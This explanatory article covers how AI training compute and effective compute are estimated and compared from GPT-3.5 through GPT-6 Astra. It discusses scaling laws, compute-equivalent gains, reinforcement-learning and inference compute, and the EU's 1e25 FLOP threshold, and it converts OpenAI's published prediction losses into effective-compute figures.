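# Comparing AI models across years of scaling: how to measure effective compute when reinforcement learning, test-time reasoning and product work also changed

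## Training compute, effective compute and why GPT-4 is hard to compare with later models

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. For several years, it was a good guide to how capable a new large language model would be. Effective compute is an attempt to keep a single number useful even as methods improve and training compute grows. It is the training compute that an older, fixed method would have needed to match the model's results.

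The need for a measure of effective compute grew when developers changed what they were scaling. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the change. By his account, developers from 2020 to 2023 mainly trained models on more and more internet text, with a tiny bit of other training on top. In 2024, reinforcement learning (RL) became a new focus. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. This change came between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

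### Counting operations

The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. Leading models take so many of these that researchers write the totals in powers of ten, and 2e25 stands for a 2 followed by 25 zeros. For an ordinary language model a short formula, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses, gives the approximate total:

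C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes about four more. If a network uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

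Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates its training compute at 3.8e25 FLOP. Dividing that by 6 × 405 billion gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text.

What a developer gets for the compute follows, at least where prediction is concerned, a fairly regular curve known as a scaling law:

L = E + kC^(-a)

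L is the loss, an average penalty per token on text the model has not seen. The penalty is larger when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is not fully predictable. More training can still reduce the remainder, kC^(-a), where k sets its size and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites work by Kaplan and McCandlish from the same year that found a power law of this kind over several orders of magnitude of compute.

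If a is, for example, 0.1, using ten times the compute leaves 79% of the reducible loss, and another tenfold increase leaves 79% of that. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and removes a little less loss, so people in the field almost always compare the compute of training runs by ratio rather than by difference.

### Where a modern model spends compute

The formula was made for one kind of training, but a modern model goes through several. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence that begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use as an assistant.

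Post-training then refines the base model through further training on chosen examples and through RL. The reward in RL can come from human preferences or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. RL uses compute both to generate the model's attempts, which are often long, and to update the model on them. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training until new techniques for training "reasoning models" arrived around September 2024.

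Running a trained model is called inference. It takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters, because it needs only the prediction part of the training arithmetic. Test-time reasoning means letting the model write intermediate steps before it answers. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens on a hard problem uses 2e15 FLOP, fifty times as much as it would for a direct answer of 200 tokens. It would take five billion such answers to equal a training run of 1e25 FLOP, but training happens once, while reasoning uses more compute with every answer.

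Another factor is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and further tries. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish models from systems. They class GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A harness uses little compute itself, but one that has the model try a task ten times and keeps the best attempt multiplies inference compute by about ten.

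Training compute covers pretraining and, in careful counts, post-training, but nothing after that. This omission mattered less for GPT-4 as OpenAI first released it. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, so the figure leaves out more of what produces later models' scores.

### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

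When a developer finds a better way to train models, the same capability takes less training compute, so the whole curve on a chart of capability against training compute shifts to the left. A February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter essay on software progress uses this shift to define effective compute. The factor by which the curve shifts is the efficiency gain, and effective compute is that gain multiplied by the training compute actually used.

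The idea of effective compute predates GPT-4. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much compute it took to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold. Between 2012 and 2018 it fell 25-fold, while the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold. They multiplied the two figures to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, which they called more speculative than the rest of their paper. The estimate is based on giving the models of 2012 more compute, more parameters, enough data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they match the models of 2018.

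In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied the same thinking to single improvements and named the result the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. They take the score of a model trained with compute C plus the improvement, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match it. The CEG is C′/C. If a model trained on 2e25 FLOP with a new method scores the same as an old-method model trained on 1e26 FLOP, the new method has a CEG of 5, and the model's effective compute is 1e26 FLOP.

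The scaling law shows how such a factor can arise. If the new method lowers k to k′ and leaves E and a unchanged, setting the old and new losses equal gives a CEG of (k/k′)^(1/a). With a at 0.1 again, a method that cuts k by only 15% has a CEG of about 5, since (1/0.85)^10 is roughly 5.1. Because the curve is so flat, a small improvement in prediction is equivalent to a large increase in compute, and a small error in measuring the loss becomes a large error in effective compute.

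In that example the CEG is 5 at every scale, because only k changed. If the new method also changes the exponent, the CEG depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the CEG as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single multiplier is then the value of f at one stated scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of a hypothetical innovation that saves a factor of two in a network of 1e5 parameters and a factor of ten in one of 1e15. Tests on small networks alone would greatly underestimate its savings in large ones.

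The choice of test matters at least as much. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points to the difficulty of defining a "level of performance", which seems to depend on the benchmark chosen. For example, Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of InstructGPT, an OpenAI method of fine-tuning on human examples and preferences. They put it above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many more. An average of these results would be hard to interpret, and they warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the training compute.

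Hernandez and Brown could measure how much less compute later models needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They could not measure how much compute AlexNet itself had saved, because nobody had scaled an earlier design that far, and they suspected that this unmeasured saving was the larger one. For example, they thought DQN, an early game-playing system, might have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to reach AlphaGo's level at Go. Catch-up progress (the fall in compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached) is therefore much easier to observe than frontier progress (the gain in the best performance available). *GATE* notes that effective compute does not distinguish between the two.

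### The puzzle of GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4 or GPT-5, but outside estimates put GPT-5 at only about 2.5 times GPT-4, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In Epoch AI's comparison, the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. These gains are of the same order, even though compute grew about 100-fold in the first step and only about 2.5-fold in the second. METR has since revised its measurements, but this contrast hardly depends on the exact ratio.

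*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives two explanations for the lack of larger models: a shortage of chips and the lower cost of improving models through post-training. It also traces how some people came to conclude that scaling has stopped mattering, from headlines in the autumn of 2024 through the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 to the smaller GPT-5. On chips, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP, roughly where the old trend would have put GPT-5, would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more. On cost, when post-training takes 1% of the training budget, tripling it adds 2% to the total, while tripling pretraining nearly triples the total. Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

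At those prices, it makes sense for a developer to spend the money on post-training, regardless of what a bigger pretraining run would have achieved. This advantage shrinks as post-training becomes a large share of the total, because tripling it then comes close to tripling the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the growth rates of the time to last not much more than another year. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, does give the sceptics some support. According to Transformer, it had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. But xAI's methods also differed from its rivals', so the comparison is as much about efficiency as about scale.

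A quick calculation seems to support the opposite conclusion, that each unit of compute now improves models far more than it used to. If a hundredfold increase in compute lengthened the time horizon 36-fold, a 25-fold lengthening should have taken about 60 times the compute at the same rate. OpenAI did it with 2.5 times the compute, which would make a FLOP in 2025 as effective as about 25 FLOP in 2023.

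The inputs don't measure quite what the calculation needs, and the resulting errors run in different directions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through better methods as well as more compute, so the same improvement with GPT-3's methods would have taken more than a hundredfold increase in compute. This makes 25 too low. However, the 2.5 leaves out the compute GPT-5 can use to reason at length before it answers, which makes 25 too high. OpenAI (2025) measured its published GPT-5 scores at high reasoning effort, the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. A developer may also use a larger model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI points out that it is then unclear whether to include the larger model's training compute.

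Some estimates are much higher than 25. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates roughly 16 to 60 times per year with post-training included. That rate is based on the models that reached a given score with the least training compute, so it measures catch-up progress. Applying it to the best models of each year would assume that the frontier moves at the same speed, which is in doubt.

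### Three questions that get mixed up

Part of the disagreement seems to come from people asking different questions. Somebody who wants to know how much the base model has improved should look at pretraining alone. Effective compute measures how much compute old methods would have needed to reach the same result. A customer mostly cares what a given sum will buy.

Different measures of progress can give completely different answers for the same model. Suppose a developer keeps last year's base model and adds RL that trains it to reason, which makes its answers ten times as long. The base model has not improved. But Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning techniques allow the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, so matching the new model with the old methods would have taken about ten times the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 10. If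 the price per token is unchanged, a customer now pays ten times as much for a problem the old model could already solve directly, but can also solve some problems that the old model could not.

Epoch AI stresses that the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, even though users pay for inference on every use. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed o3, its earlier reasoning model, with 50–80% fewer output tokens. Using fewer tokens lowers the user's bill, but training compute doesn't measure that saving.

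### Who needs the answers

Forecasters can project chips and spending with some confidence, but to forecast capability they need to know what results a given amount of compute will produce. Epoch AI's essay on software progress explains why this matters. If methods improve very fast, leading developers could reach a given capability with much less compute than today's methods need, and others could follow soon afterwards.

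The European Union's AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP of training compute as a threshold for extra duties on general-purpose models. Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level by about mid-2025, and projects tens to hundreds of models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030. Such a threshold works only as long as training compute tracks what a model can do. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the post-training enhancements they surveyed improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, while the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A model below the threshold could therefore match one well above it on some tasks.

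Regulators and researchers also have to deal with developers who do not disclose their compute. Epoch AI has sometimes estimated the missing figures from benchmark scores. It declined to do so for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, because the extra compute they use at inference may have changed the relation between training compute and score.

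## What training-compute estimates count and leave out

Few developers of closed models publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to make one. If the developer has disclosed the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the formula 6ND gives the total, and Epoch AI prefers this method. Otherwise, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Utilisation is typically 30–50% in large training runs. When details of both the model and the hardware are missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores.

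### GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP, based on secondhand reports about the hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Transformer, concluded from leaked data that OpenAI ran about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3.1e14 FLOP per second, so at 30–50% utilisation the run would total between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure implies utilisation of about a third.

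Epoch AI nevertheless gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a grade that allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction. If the leak is right, the true figure must be far less than 31 times the estimate, because 25,000 A100s running at full speed for 100 days could do at most about 6.7e25 FLOP. The grade makes more sense if it allows for the leak being wrong.

The figures for GPT-4.5 are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI's table of large models, from around mid-2025, lists it at 6.4e25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. Others put it at about ten times. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* suggests "possibly 10x more" compute than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but bases that number on a general remark by OpenAI that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities.

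The 6.4e25 estimate apparently comes from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI used models with known training compute to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then read off the compute that matched the score of the model being estimated, and took the median over all benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of models for which it was known and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error ran from 1.1 to 5.0.

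Epoch AI fitted the curves behind this estimate only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, so the estimate is closer to *effective* compute, measured relative to models of that generation. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 less efficiently than this, or if the benchmarks missed some of the gains from the extra compute, the estimate of its training compute will be too low. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates are already based on an assumed relationship between the two.

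When Epoch AI analysed OpenAI's 2024 spending, it used GPT-4.5's cluster size and training time instead of its FLOP, because the evidence for the hardware figures was better. It estimated that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (the generation of Nvidia chips after the A100) for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low values give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high values give 5.6e26. The geometric mean is 2.6e26, about twelve times GPT-4's training compute.

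Epoch AI did not turn the cluster estimate into a FLOP figure, so it would be too strong to say that it endorsed "ten times GPT-4". But its later inputs fit a tenfold increase well and are hard to reconcile with 6.4e25, which is only about half of the low end. The chip count might even be too low, because Epoch AI tied it to one Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as recalling that no single cluster had enough compute and that OpenAI had to train across several.

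### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is about 5e25 FLOP, with a total probably under 1e26. Epoch AI assumes a smaller base model than GPT-4.5's and RL that used 10% to 200% as much compute as pretraining. That RL range alone puts the total anywhere from 1.1 to 3 times the pretraining compute, a factor of 2.7. A total of 5e25 could be 4.5e25 of pretraining plus a little RL, or 1.7e25 of pretraining, less than GPT-4 had, plus twice as much RL. The split matters a great deal for judging whether the base model improved.

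The range is this wide because RL compute was growing very fast from a small start. For o1 and OpenAI's other early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. It also mentions an estimate that developers could scale this kind of training tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% to 100% of the base model's compute in eight months.

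Tripling a small post-training budget was much cheaper than tripling pretraining, but this doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, or give a smaller model enough RL to reach GPT-4.5's total training compute. Epoch AI attributes both choices mostly to time. A larger model takes longer to work through its practice tasks, every new recipe needs experiments, and people have to design and collect the tasks. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

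A smaller model is also cheaper to run. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, meaning trained a small model to imitate it. All of this is inference from outside the company, but it fits a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even as the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

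### What became of the GPT-6 forecast

If OpenAI held back because it was short of time and chips, a larger run should have followed once it had more of both. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later and described its training run as the company's largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

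PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that the chips came from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, which is two and a half times as fast as the H100 at the same precision. 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said the company had used the 100,000 GPUs for pretraining. This detail matters because a developer could also use a cluster of that size for RL.

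There seems to be no public estimate of Astra's training compute in FLOP, and Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. But the chip count allows a rough check of Epoch AI's forecast. A Blackwell chip peaks at about 2.5e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would do 8.6e24 FLOP a day. At that rate, they would pass the middle of the range for GPT-4.5 in about a month, so the forecast was right unless the run was very short.

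Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives the training run a duration of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 GPUs would perform about 8e26 to 1e27 FLOP in that time. This is a rough guess, because Infobae names no source for the duration. It calculates the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the duration and an hourly price, so the cost isn't independent evidence of the run's size. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027, and the estimate is too uncertain to show whether Astra reached that size sooner.

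Even a published total would need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much of the model's compute went into safety and alignment. That compute belongs in the total, but it isn't meant to raise benchmark scores.

### Counting reinforcement learning

Training compute for RL includes both generating attempts and training on them. For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes about 6N, as in pretraining. If the developer trains once on all T generated tokens, RL adds about 8NT FLOP.

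Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 1e11 × 3e13 = 1.8e25 FLOP. If the model then writes 5 trillion tokens during RL, writing them takes 1e24 FLOP and training on them takes 3e24, so RL adds 4e24 FLOP, or 22% of the pretraining compute. A developer may well discard some attempts, such as those on tasks the model always gets right, because the model learns nothing from them. If the developer trains on only half of the tokens, RL adds 2.5e24 FLOP, or 14%. Neither figure includes the compute used by a second model to grade the answers, if there is one.

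RL's share of GPU time can be much higher than its share of FLOP. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In RL, the model writes its attempts one token after another, and at each step the chip must fetch the parameters from memory before doing any arithmetic. Some attempts also end long before others, which can leave chips idle.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%, so these numbers are rough. The RL in the example uses only 22% as many FLOP as pretraining, but it takes two thirds as much GPU time if utilisation is 30% for pretraining and 10% for RL. If RL utilisation is instead 3%, which is within the appendix's range, RL takes more than twice as much GPU time as pretraining.

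A claim that a developer now spends as much on RL as on pretraining is ambiguous. If it refers to money or GPU time, RL might still account for only a third as many FLOP as pretraining, or fewer, because utilisation is lower during RL. For the same reason, an estimate that multiplies chips by days and applies pretraining utilisation to the whole period will overestimate the FLOP of a model that had a lot of RL.

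Epoch AI's database has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, so anyone comparing an older model with a newer one should check where each model's RL compute is recorded. In the example, the training-compute estimate could be 1.8e25 or 2.2e25 FLOP, depending on the columns used.

### Experiments, failed runs and borrowed data

These figures all cover the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer runs experiments at various sizes, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

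These shares are rough. OpenAI's spending figures come from investor documents that included projections, and Epoch AI had to guess over how many years the company had spread part of the cost. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, and leaving the whole Hailuo family out of the final runs lowers the share to about 12%. The shares are also measured in dollars. Experiments probably get fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle between jobs and during debugging, so final runs might make up a somewhat larger share of FLOP. Still, only a very large error would make final runs the majority at OpenAI.

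Research spending can also rise while the compute used for the final run falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and concludes that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less. Experiments can now be very large, too. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could already repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month.

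Experiments clearly belong in a comparison of the cost of progress, but adding them to the final run when measuring effective compute would count the same thing twice. The developer found its better methods through those experiments, and the efficiency factor already includes the benefit of those methods. A competitor that learns the methods from a paper or a rumour gets the same factor without running the experiments. Denain and Wu looked at the three companies' shares for signs that followers can skip experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and they regard the evidence as inconclusive.

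Synthetic data (training text written by a model) is harder to classify as counted or left out. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 partly on data from smaller models. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei denying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet involved a larger or more expensive model in any way.

Writing the text takes fairly little compute. A teacher model with a trillion active parameters uses 2e24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, about 11% of the pretraining compute of the 100-billion-parameter model above. But the teacher's own training might have taken 1e26 FLOP or more. Counting all of that toward the student makes the student look extremely inefficient, especially if the same teacher also serves customers and trains other students. If the estimate leaves it out entirely, the student's methods look better than they are, because nobody could have repeated the result without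 a teacher.

When a developer trains on outputs from a rival's model, generating those outputs can take very little compute. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and 100 billion active parameters, Claude used about 5e21 FLOP to write them, or 0.03% of the pretraining compute in the example. Including this compute would barely change a FLOP count, so any gain from the exchanges would be mistaken for algorithmic progress by MiniMax.

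### Sparse and overtrained models

Two models with the same training compute can also differ a lot in how well the developer used it. In a sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model, each token passes through only some parts of the network. A sparse model that has 800 billion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token takes the same compute per token as an ordinary, or dense, model with 100 billion. The sparse model has far more room to store what it learns, but it needs more memory.

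DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model, may be an example. It had the largest error among the results that Epoch AI lists from a check of its benchmark method. DeepSeek used 1.0e24 FLOP to train the model, but the method estimated 4.6e24 from the model's scores. Sparsity is probably not the only reason, since DeepSeek's methods also differed in other ways. But a FLOP comparison would place the model well below dense models that it could match.

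Overtraining creates the opposite error. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more, and some balance between the two gives the lowest loss. Developers often choose a much smaller model and more text than this balance calls for, because small models take less compute to run. Suppose that a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 7.5 trillion tokens performs as well as one with 100 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion. The smaller model took 1.8e25 FLOP to train, twice as much as the larger one, but it saves 2e11 FLOP on every token it processes in use. These savings offset the extra 9e24 FLOP of training after 45 trillion tokens, including those the model generates during RL.

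If a developer doubles training compute by moving from a balanced model to an overtrained one with the same capability, effective compute per FLOP appears to halve. This happens because the developer has used more compute in training so that the model needs less to run, not because the methods got worse.

Numerical precision also makes compute estimates harder to compare. Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. But chips do 8-bit operations faster, and Denain and Wu assume a peak speed about 50% higher for the model in their sample that used them. At the same utilisation, a developer that switches to 8-bit training records 50% more FLOP from the same chips and hours, but may not get 50% more useful training.

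### Near a legal threshold

Analysts can report training compute as a range, but regulators applying a legal threshold must decide whether a model is over it. Under the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, that decision can depend on what is counted. A model with 8e24 FLOP of pretraining would reach 9.8e24 with RL in the same proportion as above, still under the threshold. Counting another 5e23 FLOP that a teacher model used to write training data would bring the total to 1.03e25, just over it.

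Inflection AI's model Inflection-2.5 is an example. The company reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold. Epoch AI instead lists the model at 1.0e25 FLOP, the figure the company reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 performed better and Epoch AI assumed it took at least as much compute. The GPT-4 estimate relies on a leak, so either figure for Inflection-2.5 is defensible.

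The number of models in a count depends on whether later modifications are treated as separate models. Epoch AI lists Llama 3.1 405B and its fine-tuned versions as one entry because, as of mid-2025, it expected that the EU would not regulate such versions separately unless they significantly changed the base model's risk. It placed 33 models at or above the threshold and found another 22 that it believed were below it but could not confidently rule out.

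## Evidence from prediction loss

Compute estimates cover what a developer puts into a model, while prediction loss measures the result of pretraining, at least on next-token prediction, the task it directly teaches. This loss is the average penalty per token, also called log-perplexity, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.91 is a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

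### Putting time into the scaling law

The method goes back to March 2024. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. All of them used one of three long-established test sets, two made from Wikipedia articles and one called the Penn Treebank. The starting point was a scaling law with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of training text:

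L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the irreducible loss. The second term is the error from having only N parameters, and the third is the error from having only D tokens of text. If a developer keeps N and D in balance as compute C grows, both errors shrink together and the law reduces to the simpler curve L = E + kC^(-a), where a = αβ/(α+β).

To bring in progress over time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the year of publication, Y, counted from a reference year, Y₀:

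N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

The law therefore treats a newer model as if it were larger and trained on more data than it was. If α′ is 0.5, for example, a model with 10 billion parameters published two years after the reference year counts as one with 27 billion. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

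The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means the compute needed to reach a fixed loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the law. Pooling the ten that best predicted the loss of models left out of the fit gave a similar central figure, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. By their estimate, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, lowered the reducible loss by only 4.6%, but matching that improvement without it would have taken about 7 times the compute (somewhere between 3 and 46 times).

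The law also assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Versions in which the exponents changed over time fitted the data about as well, so the data can't show whether this assumption is true, and later experiments that retrained older designs produced evidence against it. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving, but no comparison within the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold one. The effects of better methods and greater scale are also hard to separate because the newest models were usually the largest. The fit also counts any improvement in training text as algorithmic progress.

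The analysis covers only pretraining, and it ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. It also has little on closed frontier models, because their developers kept their losses secret.

### OpenAI's published losses

That changed when OpenAI disclosed the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5 in "Perplexity and Intelligence", an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the essay to 22 November 2026. The test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase, and Hindustan Times describes this text as a fixed snapshot held out of training. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to exceed them until they can better monitor what their models do.

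GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, the loss then changed very little for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2 in late 2025. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and kept falling through 2026. Pachocki mentions a model at about 0.76, apparently GPT-6.2, and the chart also includes an unreleased model with an even lower loss.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text and MAI-2 Base has the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) as OpenAI's models.

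Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. This fits the estimates that GPT-5's pretraining used between slightly less compute than GPT-4's and about twice as much. But the gap in prediction loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is only about 0.08, so a decline of 0.04 could look flat on a chart and still correspond to a lot of compute.

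### Converting loss into effective compute

Converting a change in loss into an equivalent change in compute requires three numbers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows two of them, and perhaps nobody knows the third, so the following conversion is only an illustration.

Suppose GPT-4 used eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, and that both models lie on the same curve, L = E + kC^(-a). OpenAI has not published the compute of either. The ratio of their reducible losses is then 8^a, which gives the exponent once E has a value. A later model with loss L has an effective compute, as a multiple of GPT-4's, of:

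((L₄ − E)/(L − E))^(1/a)

L₄ is GPT-4's loss. This calculation needs more than two decimals, so the example uses losses of 0.986 for GPT-3.5, 0.913 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for the newest model, which round to the figures in OpenAI's essay. If E is 0.5, the reducible losses are 0.486, 0.413 and 0.261. The ratio of the first two is 1.18, so a is about 0.078, and (0.413/0.261)^(1/0.078) is about 350.

| Irreducible loss (E) | Exponent (a) | Loss expected from 10 times GPT-4's compute | Effective compute at 0.761, relative to GPT-4 | Further increase needed to reach 0.70 |
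|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.84 | 140× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.84 | 350× | 30× |
| 0.65 | 0.118 | 0.85 | 1,500× | 870× |

The irreducible loss, E, hardly matters for a step about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, since ten times GPT-4's compute should give a loss of about 0.84 or 0.85 whatever its value. Further out, the three curves separate, because a model at 0.76 has achieved only a small part of the possible improvement if E is 0 and most of it if E is 0.65. This matters for Pachocki's argument because he expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. As the last column shows, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 might take a tenfold or a nearly thousandfold increase in effective compute, depending on E.

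Ho and colleagues could set E to zero in their preferred version because this made no practical difference to their doubling times. Their fit used hundreds of models spanning eight orders of magnitude of compute, but the conversion here sets the exponent from one pair of models and then extrapolates well beyond them.

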